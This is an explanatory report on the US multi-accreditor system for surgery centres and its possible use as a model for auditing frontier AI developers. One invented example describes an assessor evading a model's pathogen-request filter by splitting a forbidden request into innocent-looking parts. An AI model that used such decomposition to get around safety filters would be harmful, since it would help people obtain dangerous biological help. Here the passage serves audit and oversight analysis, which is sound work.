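# Competing accreditors under one federal regulator: the US surgery centre model applied to AI safety audits

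## What is a multi-accreditor system, and why is it raised for AI developers?

In a multi-accreditor system, a government agency writes the safety rules for an industry, approves several private organisations to inspect against those rules, and accepts their findings in place of its own inspection. Each business chooses which organisation inspects it, so the organisations compete for customers. The United States regulates much of its health care this way, including ambulatory surgical centers ("surgery centres" from here on), which operate on patients who go home without a hospital stay. In 2026 researchers, campaigners and members of Congress proposed something similar for the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

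### The three levels

In the health-care version, the top level is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS issues the health and safety requirements that a facility must meet before Medicare will pay it, which for surgery centres are called the Conditions for Coverage. Private accreditors are the middle level. CMS's guide *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* lists nine for its main programmes, including the Joint Commission and DNV Healthcare, though not all nine deal with surgery centres. The facilities at the bottom level are hospitals, hospices, dialysis clinics, laboratories and surgery centres.

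A surgery centre that wants Medicare's money can ask for an inspection, or survey, by either a state agency working on CMS's behalf or an accreditor. If the accreditor passes it, CMS treats the centre as having met the federal conditions, a legal effect known as deemed status. CMS gives an accreditor this power only if its standards are at least as strict as Medicare's and its surveys are comparable to the states' own. An accreditor can add any standards it likes beyond that minimum, so two accreditors may hold their clients to different rules and both satisfy CMS.

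For a few services, such as MRI scanning and home infusion of drugs, there is no state route, and the private accreditor is the only routine inspector. This version is closer to what most people have in mind for AI.

Medicare pays the surgery centre for operating on Medicare patients, and the surgery centre pays its accreditor. CMS does not pay the accreditor for the survey. This arrangement is slightly awkward because the accreditor's income comes from the organisation it inspects.

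An accreditor can refuse or withdraw accreditation, but it cannot fine a centre or shut it. CMS can cut a centre off from Medicare whoever accredited it. It can also withdraw its approval from an accreditor, which would then lose the clients who wanted accreditation for Medicare. Centres can penalise accreditors too, although no regulation lists this as a sanction, because a centre that finds its accreditor too demanding can take its fee to a rival. Critics of competing accreditors worry most about this. Choosing the accreditor likely to be most lenient is usually called "accreditor shopping". Competition could also make accreditors stricter, if facilities or their insurers prefer one whose approval is taken seriously.

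### Audit, certification, accreditation, licensing

People who write about AI oversight use these four words loosely, and one of them has two incompatible meanings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from AI research institutes, universities and auditing start-ups, describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims. It is meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. An audit ends in a report and doesn't have to lead to any further action. A surgery centre survey is an audit in this sense, although health care rarely uses the word for it.

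Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. The evidence often comes from an audit. CMS uses "certification" more narrowly, mainly for the process in which state surveyors inspect a facility on its behalf.

A licence is a government's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, so a surgery centre cannot operate without one in a state that requires it. Accreditation for Medicare is voluntary by comparison. A centre without it can use the state route, or can treat only patients who pay some other way.

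The word "accreditation" has two meanings. In US health care, the facility receives accreditation. In the usage of international standards bodies, the inspector receives it. An accreditation body confirms that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial, and the certifier then certifies companies. Writers on AI mostly follow the second usage. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of US listed companies. "AI needs accreditation" can therefore mean that somebody should inspect the developers or that somebody should vet the inspectors, and readers from hospitals and readers from cybersecurity will understand it differently.

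The table compares the two usages with the terms in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the oversight of advanced AI. The bill's entries follow its July 2026 text, which calls its private auditors "independent verification organizations" (IVOs).

| | US health care | International standards | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the inspector | CMS *approves* an accreditor | An accreditation body *accredits* a certifier | The Commerce Department *licenses* an IVO |
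| Who inspects the organisation | The accreditor *accredits* a facility | The certifier *certifies* a company | The IVO *assesses* a developer |

From here on, we use these terms as they are used in health care. An accreditor accredits the organisation it inspects, and a regulator approves or licenses the accreditor. We state explicitly when a proposal would accredit the auditors instead.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

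A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The heavier duties depend on revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

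Brundage and colleagues prefer a capability threshold that includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They reason that risk depends more directly on what a system can do than on what it cost to build. A computation threshold is easier to check, and a company knows before training whether it will cross it. But a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, so the bill lets the Commerce Department raise it.

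A frontier AI framework is the developer's own written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. The bill has a precise idea of catastrophe: a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have done so by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A framework under the bill would have to explain, among other things:

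- which results in testing would mark a model as dangerous;
- how the company decides whether to release a model, or to use it internally;
- how it protects the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) from theft;
- what it does when something goes wrong.

The developer writes all this itself. The bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements, but the developer would choose its own thresholds and safeguards within them.

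### Compliance and adequacy

An outsider can ask a developer whether it follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough.

A compliance audit answers the first question. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire a third party each year to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and to describe any material departures. Illinois has already enacted a version of this requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors there will confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

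An adequacy assessment answers the second question, and it is much harder. Under the bill, only very large developers would undergo one, and the licensed IVOs would carry it out and report at least every six months. Their benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of each. The definition sets out what to weigh but provides no unit for weighing it and no method for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

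An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a developer named Quillmoor makes three promises in its framework. Before each release, staff will ask the model 50 biology questions. If it answers more than 30 correctly, engineers will install a filter that blocks requests about pathogens. The head of safety will sign off the result. The compliance auditor checks the records for the year's four releases and finds that staff ran the test each time, the two models that scored above 30 got the filter, and the head of safety signed off all four results. The auditor correctly passes Quillmoor because it kept all three promises.

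An adequacy assessor then reads the same framework and finds three faults. The 50 questions come from undergraduate textbooks, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone through the difficult steps of making a weapon. The assessor gets past the filter in an afternoon by splitting one forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones. The framework also covers only releases, and Quillmoor's engineers have spent five months using a stronger model internally that nobody has tested. Quillmoor fails the assessment even though it kept all its promises. Minimum requirements like those the bill proposes would catch the third fault, because the bill would have frameworks cover every frontier model, but they might well miss the other two.

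CMS writes the Conditions for Coverage, which set out in advance what counts as good enough for every surgery centre, so a centre cannot pass by setting itself an easy target. CMS may have chosen badly on some points, but the accreditor does not have to decide again at each visit what is good enough. An AI auditor has only the developer's own document and a broad statutory phrase about benefits and risks, and neither provides a standard specific enough to audit against and common to all developers. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour auditing, accept that it depends on auditors having a meaningful set of standards to apply.

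The bill looks more like the surgery centre system on money and penalties. The developer chooses and pays its compliance auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. It also chooses its IVO from the licensed ones. An IVO could not itself punish a developer. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Federal and state attorneys general would handle fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department could revoke the IVO's licence.

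### Why AI, and why now

There are two arguments for having several private inspectors check AI safety. The first concerns capacity. Brundage and colleagues do not want companies "grading their own homework", but they also doubt that it is wise to rely on governments alone for the expertise and speed needed. A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists to inspect every developer might still be able to supervise a few firms that can. The second concerns change. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that a legislature cannot write perfect rules once and leave them unchanged. It would prefer a system that licenses competing verifiers, lets them improve their methods, and removes those whose work proves inadequate. Fathom is promoting its own preferred model, and the obvious objection is accreditor shopping. Brundage and colleagues want standard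 terms of engagement to stop companies from hunting for a favourable auditor.

The question is pressing in December 2026 because AI audits are due to begin before there is an agreed way to decide who is qualified to perform them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the law as the only US AI law with such a requirement. In September, six companies promised outside audits in an accord with the White House that came with no announced means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place a month later, by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI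 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, so her preferred remedy calls for more caution than her account of what the accord leaves out.

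US health care has faced the same problem, that someone must vet the private inspectors, and has dealt with it using several competing accreditors. What could the surgery centre model offer whoever ends up overseeing AI developers, and where does it stop fitting, given that developers still write most of their own safety rules?

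## How does a surgery centre get accredited and qualify for Medicare payment?

The 1965 law that created Medicare let hospitals qualify through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit body founded in 1951. Federal conditions for surgery centres took effect in 1982, according to CMS's *Ambulatory Surgical Centers*. Since 1996, surgery centres have been able to enter Medicare through accreditation by the Accreditation Association for Ambulatory Health Care (AAAHC), a private body formed in 1979 that specialises in care outside hospitals.

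Four accreditors now have CMS's approval for surgery centres: AAAHC, the Joint Commission, QUAD A (formally the American Association for Accreditation of Ambulatory Surgery Facilities) and the Accreditation Commission for Health Care (ACHC). The United States has roughly 6,000 Medicare-certified centres. In a letter to CMS, AAAHC (2025) counted more than 1,000 with deemed status through its own programme and called itself the leading accreditor. If "leading" means largest, the four can hardly have much more than 4,000 deemed centres between them, and probably have far fewer. So a large minority of centres, and possibly most, still rely on state inspectors.

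Tarrow Creek, an invented surgery centre, will show how the process works. It has two operating rooms, where its doctors remove cataracts and perform colonoscopies. Most people who need a cataract removed are old enough for Medicare, so the centre can't stay open long without Medicare payments.

### The fourteen conditions

Tarrow Creek has to meet the same Conditions for Coverage whoever inspects it. The eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, lists fourteen in *Part 416—Ambulatory Surgical Services* (42 CFR part 416). Each condition covers one subject, and most contain narrower standards.

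| Subject | One thing the centre must do |
|---|---|
| State licensing | Comply with the state's licensing requirements |
| Governing body and management | Have a procedure for moving emergency patients to a local hospital immediately |
| Surgical services | Have a physician assess the risk of the procedure immediately before surgery |
| Quality assessment and improvement | Track adverse events and examine their causes |
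| Environment | Have a separate recovery room and waiting area |
| Medical staff | Periodically review which procedures each doctor may perform |
| Nursing | Have a registered nurse available for emergencies whenever a patient is present |
| Medical records | Record allergies and abnormal drug reactions |
| Drugs | Follow every spoken drug order with a written one that the physician signs |
| Laboratory and radiology | Use radiology only where it is integral to a procedure |
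| Patient rights | Tell patients their rights, aloud and in writing, before surgery |
| Infection control | Put a professional with infection-control training in charge |
| Admission, assessment and discharge | Have the operating physician sign a discharge order |
| Emergency preparedness | Run an exercise to test the emergency plan at least once a year |

Some of the detailed requirements leave almost no room for interpretation. For example, if the sprinkler system is off for more than ten hours, the centre must evacuate the affected part of the building or set up a fire watch. Others require judgement, because nurses must work to "recognized standards of practice" but the rule doesn't specify whose standards.

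The infection control condition falls in between. The centre must have documents showing that it has "considered, selected, and implemented nationally recognized infection control guidelines", but the condition doesn't include instructions for washing hands or cleaning an operating table. Tarrow Creek picks a published guideline, such as one from the World Health Organization, and surveyors can then hold the centre to it. CMS can keep the rule short because professional bodies have already written detailed guidelines.

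The list has also grown since 1982. The present condition on infection control dates from 2008 and the one on emergency preparedness from 2016.

### Choosing an inspector

Tarrow Creek first gets the licence its state requires and enrols with CMS. QUAD A's *Ambulatory Surgical Center (ASC) Accreditation* tells centres to complete the enrolment form, CMS-855B, before they apply for accreditation. The centre must then choose between the state survey agency and one of the four accreditors.

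Every centre can use the state route, but a new centre may pay a private inspector instead, usually because it is faster. CMS has long told state agencies to give a low priority to the first inspection of any facility that could use an accreditor, and a centre must pay rent and salaries while it waits for a state visit. AAAHC ordinarily requires six months of operation before it will survey a centre, but its *Medicare Deemed Status Accreditation* waives this for a first Medicare survey.

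State licensing is another reason to seek accreditation. Some states accept AAAHC accreditation as grounds for a licence, so one inspection serves both purposes. AAAHC also says that private insurers, including those that sell liability cover, recognise its accreditation. This claim comes from its marketing copy, which doesn't show how many insurers require accreditation and how many only prefer it. An owner who expects to negotiate with several insurers may therefore get accredited in case some of them require it.

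The timing of inspections matters little when a centre chooses among the four accreditors. Under eCFR's *Part 488—Survey, Certification, and Enforcement Procedures*, each must agree to resurvey every centre, unannounced, no later than 36 months after the centre's previous accreditation took effect. The federal rules do not require annual inspections. AAAHC's standard term is three years, the legal maximum, and it reminds its clients that this means being ready on all 1,095 days. It sometimes adds checks during the term.

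State agencies have a looser timetable. The federal manual for their surveyors, CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix L* (2023), calls for repeat surveys "at periodic intervals" without specifying a number of months. Under the written rules, an accredited centre therefore has a firmer guarantee of reinspection than one surveyed by a state agency.

Price is harder to compare. AAAHC charges a non-refundable application fee and then a survey fee, which depends on the number of surveyors and the length of their visit. AAAHC sets both based on the centre's type, size and range of services, so Tarrow Creek has to ask for an estimate.

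The accreditors also differ in what they require beyond the federal conditions:

- ACHC requires training, at orientation and every year, in identifying patients at risk of harming themselves or others. Part 416 has no such rule. ACHC's surveyors found centres failing this standard on 27% of visits, and at one of them the facility had not known that the requirement existed.
- AAAHC requires training for clinicians on the technology they use, and expects centres that adopt AI tools to have a way of governing them.
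- QUAD A has requirements for different classes of anaesthesia, according to the contents of QUAD A's *Medicare Ambulatory Surgical Center (ASC) Accreditation Standards Manual* (2025).

The Joint Commission is the best-known accreditor of American hospitals. It accredits or certifies more than 23,000 health-care organisations and programmes, so a centre whose owners also run a hospital might choose it to deal with only one accreditor. CMS has approved it to accredit surgery centres until September 2030 (Joint Commission, 2024). ACHC's approval ends in September 2027 (CMS, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs*, 2023), so a centre that signs up with ACHC now would be relying on CMS to renew that approval partway through its three-year accreditation. This risk is probably small, since CMS has renewed ACHC's approval before.

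Who inspects a centre can also vary. AAAHC describes its process as "peer-based", educational and consultative, whereas state surveyors may answer a centre's questions but may not act as its consultants. CMS (2026) announced that a new rule will require accreditors' surveyors to take the same CMS courses as state surveyors from June 2027.

Tarrow Creek chooses AAAHC.

### The survey

The centre submits its application and fee. It declares that it meets the federal definition of a surgery centre, which requires it to perform only surgery and to expect every patient to leave within 24 hours. It must also authorise AAAHC to give the survey findings to CMS. AAAHC then decides how many surveyors to send.

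Tarrow Creek doesn't know the date of its survey in advance. AAAHC requires it to display, for at least 30 days, a notice that a survey is coming, but the notice cannot include the date. CMS (2026) said it was tightening its rules partly because some accreditors had told facilities about visits beforehand, against its policy.

Surveyors need to see a new centre perform surgery, but Medicare won't pay for surgery there yet. Tarrow Creek gets round this by starting with privately insured patients, and it has treated 40 people by the time the surveyors arrive.

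AAAHC's surveyors work from their own handbook, but their surveys have to be comparable to state surveys, so the federal manual is a good guide to what happens in one. A typical state team has two health surveyors and one fire-safety surveyor and stays for two days. At least one member must be a registered nurse with experience of surveying hospitals or surgery centres. If the centre's managers are busy operating on patients, the team waits about 15 minutes and then starts with whichever senior staff are free. A centre that refuses to let the team in risks exclusion from every federal health-care programme.

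The surveyors first ask for the day's operating list. They must watch at least one case, and because Tarrow Creek does two kinds of procedure, they should consider watching two. One surveyor picks a cataract patient, gets her consent, and follows her from preparation for surgery through to recovery. The manual advises choosing complicated cases, though preferably none with more than 90 minutes in the operating room. It also suggests staying after the patient has left to see how staff clean the room for the next patient.

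A second surveyor fills in an infection-control worksheet that CMS developed with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, while others read patients' records and staff files. Under the manual, it is "never sufficient" to confirm that the centre has the right policy on paper, and surveyors must find out whether people follow it. According to the manual, they should ask a nurse "If you smelled smoke, what would you do?" rather than whether the centre has an emergency procedure.

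On the last afternoon, the team goes through all its findings with Tarrow Creek's managers. It doesn't rank the findings or give an overall verdict, even a favourable one, so the managers don't yet know how badly the centre has done.

### Grading and correction

Suppose the surveyors read 12 patient records and found that four had no signed discharge order. Suppose they also saw an anaesthetist use the same syringe on two patients, which can pass on blood-borne infections.

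The missing orders are probably a standard-level deficiency, the mildest grade, which means the centre has broken part of a condition without failing the condition as a whole. The syringe is much more serious. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes a condition-level deficiency as one that substantially limits the centre's ability to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. A single dangerous act can be enough, so Tarrow Creek could fail the condition even if the rest of its infection-control programme were excellent. If the surveyors decide that the practice has caused serious harm or is likely to, they can call it "immediate jeopardy", the most serious category, which an accreditor must report to CMS within two business days.

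Several small failures can also add up to a condition-level deficiency. Surveyors weigh how much harm each one could do and how often it happened. The manual has no formula for weighing them, so two competent teams could reasonably grade the same centre differently. These differences can also affect accreditors, because CMS uses condition-level findings to judge how well they do their job.

Surveyors must record a problem even if staff fix it in front of them, but they don't cite a problem that the centre found itself and dealt with effectively before the survey. This gives centres some reason to look for their own mistakes.

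On the state route, the survey agency sends its written findings within ten working days. The centre then has ten calendar days to return a plan of correction, which must explain:

- what it will do about each deficiency, and by when;
- how this will improve the process that went wrong;
- who is responsible;
- how the centre will check that the improvement lasts.

The centre can challenge the facts if it has evidence, but CMS will not hear arguments about how serious a deficiency is. The findings and the plan become public within 90 days of the survey. Accreditors set their own timetables for notifying centres and following up, and must describe them to CMS when applying for approval.

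Tarrow Creek retrains its anaesthetists and changes its software so that staff can't close a record without a discharge order. A surveyor comes back to check. According to the surveyors' manual, a centre can carry out its whole plan and still not meet the condition.

### What surveyors most often find

A dirty syringe makes for a clear example, but most findings are more mundane. ACHC's *Surveyor Newsletter 2025* (2025) reports how often its surveyors marked centres down on each standard between June 2024 and May 2025, counting both first surveys and renewals. Fourteen standards came up on more than a quarter of visits. These were the five most frequent:

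| Standard | Share of surveys with a citation |
|---|---|
| Content of medical records | 63% |
| Files on doctors' qualifications and privileges | 57% |
| Sanitary environment | 43% |
| Oversight of contractors | 39% |
| Temperature, humidity and airflow | 35% |

These figures cover only ACHC's clients, and ACHC gives neither the number of surveys nor the severity of the findings. An undated form counts the same as a filthy floor. One missing element in a few files can be enough for a citation, so the 63% figure doesn't mean that 63% of centres are dangerous, or even that 63% have bad records. The figures do show that accreditors regularly find centres breaking definite rules, including centres that had been through the process before and presumably knew what to expect.

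Some of ACHC's examples suggest that the top two are more than paperwork problems. At one centre, nine of 20 records contained an anaesthesia evaluation that the clinician had signed after the patient went home. Another centre's files had the same note for three patients, that a physician had evaluated them and they were ready for discharge, although all three had gone to the emergency room.

Surveyors made other findings by observation alone. They saw used alcohol wipes and needle caps under an operating table just before the next case, and they saw two staff members swap dirty gloves for clean ones without cleaning their hands.

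Many citations were for breaking the centre's own rules. One centre's policy was to stop operating if the temperature went out of range until someone had fixed it. On two days, staff recorded temperatures that were too high and went ahead with 15 procedures anyway. Here the surveyor was in effect carrying out a compliance audit. But even if the centre deleted its temperature policy, ACHC's standard on operating-room temperature and the federal condition on a safe environment would still apply.

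### Deemed status and renewal

AAAHC is now satisfied with Tarrow Creek, but it cannot admit the centre to Medicare. For deemed status under part 488, the centre must have applied for and received accreditation from an approved accreditor, the accreditor must have recommended it to CMS, and CMS must have accepted the recommendation and found that the centre meets all the other requirements for taking part. CMS "may" then deem the centre compliant, so the government makes the final decision.

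CMS sends Tarrow Creek two copies of an agreement. The centre signs and returns both, and CMS sends one back with the date it takes effect. Medicare can pay for operations from that date.

The centre promises in the agreement to keep meeting the conditions and to tell CMS promptly if it stops doing so. It must also accept government inspections. CMS has states inspect a sample of accredited centres as a check on the accreditors, and it can send a state team after a serious complaint, whether the complaint comes from a patient or appears in a newspaper.

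If Tarrow Creek stops meeting the conditions, CMS can end the agreement with 15 days' notice. Payment stops on the date of termination. The centre may appeal. To sign a new agreement, it has to satisfy CMS that the original problem is gone and won't come back. From June 2027, terminated centres will also find it harder to return to Medicare through an accreditor.

If nothing goes wrong, AAAHC's surveyors return before the three years are up, again without warning. By then Tarrow Creek handles 120 cases a month. On the state route, surveyors would read at least 20 records at any centre with more than 50 cases a month, chosen to cover its different procedures and doctors. The sample should include the records of every patient who died or had to go to hospital.

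The centre could also decide to leave AAAHC. If the centre is in good standing, Part 488 requires AAAHC to keep it accredited until its chosen withdrawal date or the end of its accreditation term, whichever comes first. Tarrow Creek can therefore arrange a survey with one of the other three accreditors before it leaves, and continue to receive Medicare payments in the meantime.

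## How does the federal agency approve accreditors and check their work?

Tarrow Creek's accreditation counts with Medicare only because CMS has approved AAAHC's surgery centre programme. CMS approves each programme separately, so an accreditor with an approved hospital programme must apply again before it can give surgery centres deemed status. Accreditors also sell accreditation unrelated to Medicare, which CMS does not oversee, according to its *FY 2021 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2023). This non-Medicare work can be most of an accreditor's business. AAAHC (2024) counted more than 6,700 accredited organisations in all, several times its number of surgery centres with deemed status.

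### The application

Federal regulation 42 CFR 488.5 lists what an accreditor must send to CMS, including its standards, its survey procedures, the forms and instructions its surveyors use, its policies on complaints and conflicts of interest, and evidence that it has enough money and staff. The accreditor must also agree to give CMS a copy of any centre's latest survey.

The application includes a table called a crosswalk, which sets each Medicare requirement beside the accreditor's equivalent. CMS uses it to check that the accreditor has left nothing out and that each of its standards is at least as strict as Medicare's. The requirements and standards rarely match one to one. AAAHC splits Medicare's single condition on laboratory and radiology services into at least eight standards, because many centres offer only one of the two. Medicare requires an emergency exercise every year, but it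 has to be full-scale only every second year. AAAHC requires a full-scale exercise and another exercise every year, so its standard is easily strict enough.

Survey procedures are harder to compare. An accreditor's procedures must be "comparable" to those of the state agencies, which CMS says does not mean identical. In its final rule on accreditors, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (2026), CMS reviewed 22 applications it had received between 2017 and September 2021. In nine cases, the accreditor's surveyors were not reading enough records. CMS also found accreditors investigating complaints without visiting the facility, which state agencies may not do for these kinds of provider.

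CMS has 210 days to decide, counted from the day it has a complete application:

1. Within 60 days, it publishes a notice naming the accreditor and the programme, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
2. Its staff review the documents. They may also interview the accreditor's staff and watch a survey.
3. By day 210, it publishes its approval or denial. An approval can last up to six years.

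The review period doesn't start until the application is complete, and some new applicants have needed several attempts to submit a complete one. CMS has sent applications back because they lacked evidence of financial viability or described survey procedures that did not seem to be in use yet.

An accreditor must also be national. CMS had never defined this in numbers, but from June 2027 a programme will need at least five accredited facilities, in at least five of six regions of the country. AAAHC objected that this could keep new programmes out of the market. CMS replied that five facilities are not many. That seems fair, but so does AAAHC's objection, because a newcomer has to find five facilities willing to be accredited before its accreditation counts for Medicare.

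### What CMS made QUAD A change

QUAD A's renewal in 2024 shows what the review turns up. CMS announced the application in June and received no public comments. In November it approved the programme for five years, after QUAD A had made a series of corrections, which CMS's *Approval of Application by the American Association for Accreditation of Ambulatory Surgery Facilities* (2024) lists. QUAD A had to:

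- revise its standards to make sure that centres comply with state licensing requirements;
- clarify that it may recommend excusing a centre from part of the fire-safety code only if the rule would cause unreasonable hardship and the exception would not endanger patients;
- inspect centres against every part of a second building code, which covers systems such as medical gas and electricity;
- explain how many fire-safety surveyors it sends to small, medium and large centres;
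- require surveyors to have experience with both codes;
- train surveyors to describe fire-safety faults in enough detail;
- make sure that problems on the infection-control worksheet reach the final report;
- make sure that surveyors read enough patient records for the centre's caseload.

The first two corrections concern what QUAD A requires of centres, and the other six concern how it inspects them. The worksheet correction is probably the most important. Without a reliable process for the worksheet, a surveyor could note a reused syringe on it and the finding might never be included in the centre's report. QUAD A was renewing an existing approval, so some of these gaps may have existed while it was already accrediting centres for Medicare.

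AAAHC's renewal a month later involved a similar list of corrections. CMS's *Approval of Application by the Accreditation Association for Ambulatory Healthcare* (2024) includes corrections on the qualifications of fire-safety surveyors, incomplete infection-control worksheets and the choice of patient records. Nobody commented on that application either. In March 2026, CMS approved QUAD A's separate programme for rural health clinics for the full six years after one correction, which concerned when surveyors should raise a standard-level deficiency to condition level. That application received one comment.

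The public stage has added little in these cases. Private discussions between CMS and the accreditor have led to definite changes, which the accreditor makes before CMS publishes its decision.

### Validation surveys

Before approving an accreditor, CMS mostly reviews what the accreditor says it will do. To check how well accreditors actually inspect, CMS for many years had state agencies reinspect some of the same facilities, in visits it called look-back validation surveys.

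State surveyors carried out their own full survey without knowing what the accreditor had found, and had to finish within 60 days of the end of the accreditor's survey. CMS decided how many of each accreditor's clients to include based on how many facilities the accreditor accredited for Medicare and on the budget for each state and type of facility. CMS also counts inspections after serious complaints as validation surveys, but these cover facilities already under suspicion, so they can't show how an accreditor does on average.

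The programme grew from 90 look-back surveys in fiscal year 2007 to 315 in fiscal year 2019, which ended that September. In 2019, states resurveyed 67 of the 1,803 surgery centres with deemed status, or about 4%. At that pace, the average centre would have a validation survey once every 27 years. (The count of 1,803 also suggests that well over half of all Medicare-certified centres were using the state route.)

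If the state found in a validation survey that a centre failed a federal condition, CMS could remove the centre's deemed status and leave it under state supervision until it complied. Refusing the survey had the same effect.

### The disparity rate

CMS compares the state's findings with the accreditor's. A survey counts against the accreditor if the state found at least one condition-level deficiency that the accreditor did not, and it is reasonable to conclude that the deficiency already existed when the accreditor visited. The disparity rate is the share of validation surveys that count against the accreditor.

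Suppose states resurvey 100 of an accreditor's centres and find serious deficiencies in 20, of which the accreditor had caught five and missed 15. The accreditor missed 75% of the seriously deficient centres, but its disparity rate is only 15%, because that rate divides the 15 misses by all 100 resurveyed centres.

Now suppose a second accreditor has much worse clients. States find serious deficiencies at 60 of its 100 centres, and the accreditor missed the problems at 15 of those. Its disparity rate is also 15%, although it caught three-quarters of the bad centres and its rival caught only a quarter. The disparity rate cannot exceed the share of centres where the state finds serious deficiencies, so a low rate can mean a careful accreditor, good centres or a lenient state agency.

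The rate is also rather crude. An accreditor that finds four of a centre's five serious deficiencies gets the same mark as one that finds none, and an accreditor gets no credit for finding a serious problem that the state missed.

The final rule gives these figures for fiscal year 2019:

| Type of facility | Validation surveys | Facilities with deemed status | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery centres | 67 | 1,803 | 34% |
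| Hospitals | 99 | 3,332 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 466 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 449 | 46% |
| Hospices | 32 | 2,458 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 4,034 | 8% |

For surgery centres, 34% means that accreditors had missed a serious deficiency at about 23 of the 67. If the states had found serious deficiencies at all 67, the accreditors would have missed a third of the bad centres. The states presumably passed some of them, so the share missed was higher.

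However, with only 67 surveys, chance alone could move the rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so the fall from 41% the year before isn't good evidence that accreditors had improved. CMS also publishes the surgery centre results by accreditor, but these are even less reliable. If the 67 surveys were divided equally among four accreditors, each would have about 17, and one more missed centre would raise that accreditor's rate by six points.

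The figures are also old. CMS suspended look-back surveys in 2020 because of the pandemic, and even the 2026 rule relies on results from 2019. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) covers fiscal year 2021, when the suspension was still in force. CMS says its next report will cover 2022 to 2024.

Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, a trade-press article about CMS's findings on all types of facility, reports that the problems accreditors missed were concentrated in the physical environment. Fire safety, infection control and patients' rights were other recurring problems. CMS was still correcting QUAD A and AAAHC on fire safety and infection control in 2024.

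The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2004 that CMS's disparity rate could mask poor performance. It examined validation surveys of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. States found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed 123 of those. The disparity rate was therefore 25% (123 of 500), even though the Joint Commission had missed 78% of the deficient hospitals (123 of 157). The GAO also noted that the deficiencies amounted to only about 2% of the 11,000 requirements the states had checked.

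The GAO also complained that CMS could do little about it, because Congress had written the Joint Commission's authority over hospitals into the Medicare law. CMS could not restrict or remove that authority as it could with other accreditors. Congress ended this special status in 2008. The hospital disparity rate was higher in 2019 than in the GAO's sample, but the later figure covers several accreditors and far fewer hospitals, so the increase doesn't show that inspections got worse.

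### Two visits, weeks apart

Accreditors have long objected that the disparity rate compares surveys done at different times. Within six weeks, a sterilising machine can break down or an experienced nurse can leave. State surveyors at Tarrow Creek might also watch an anaesthetist who was off duty when AAAHC visited. AAAHC called deciding whether a problem had existed earlier "a wholly subjective analysis" and said it exposed accreditors to penalties based on an unprovable assumption.

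This objection is reasonable, but it applies to some findings more than others. If a fire-resistant wall is missing in March, it was almost certainly missing in January, and accreditors overlooked many faults of this kind. The definition is also meant to exclude problems that arose between the visits. And a centre that has just been surveyed has had time to fix what the accreditor found, which should make the second survey go better, so some of the bias favours the accreditors.

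A harder problem is that surveyors use their own judgement when they grade a deficiency. Sending two state teams to the same centres 60 days apart would show how often the second found something serious that the first had missed. The disparity rate has no such baseline, so nobody can say how much of the 34% was the accreditors' fault. Commenters on the 2026 rule told CMS that state agencies were inconsistent with one another, too.

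Most commenters on validation wanted CMS to phase out or abandon look-back surveys, citing their timing, the burden on facilities and the shortage of surveyors. CMS acknowledged that the surveys do not give a one-to-one comparison and removed them from its regulations.

### Watching the accreditor at work

In their place, CMS will use direct observation validation surveys. Government observers, usually one for each surveyor, will go to the facility with the accreditor's team and watch how the team works. They can suggest improvements on the spot.

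The new measure, the "process disparity rate", is the percentage of Medicare conditions that the accreditor's surveyors should have examined but that observers did not see them examine. If they should have examined 100 and observers saw them examine 75, the rate is 25%. CMS averages this rate across all the observed surveys in a programme.

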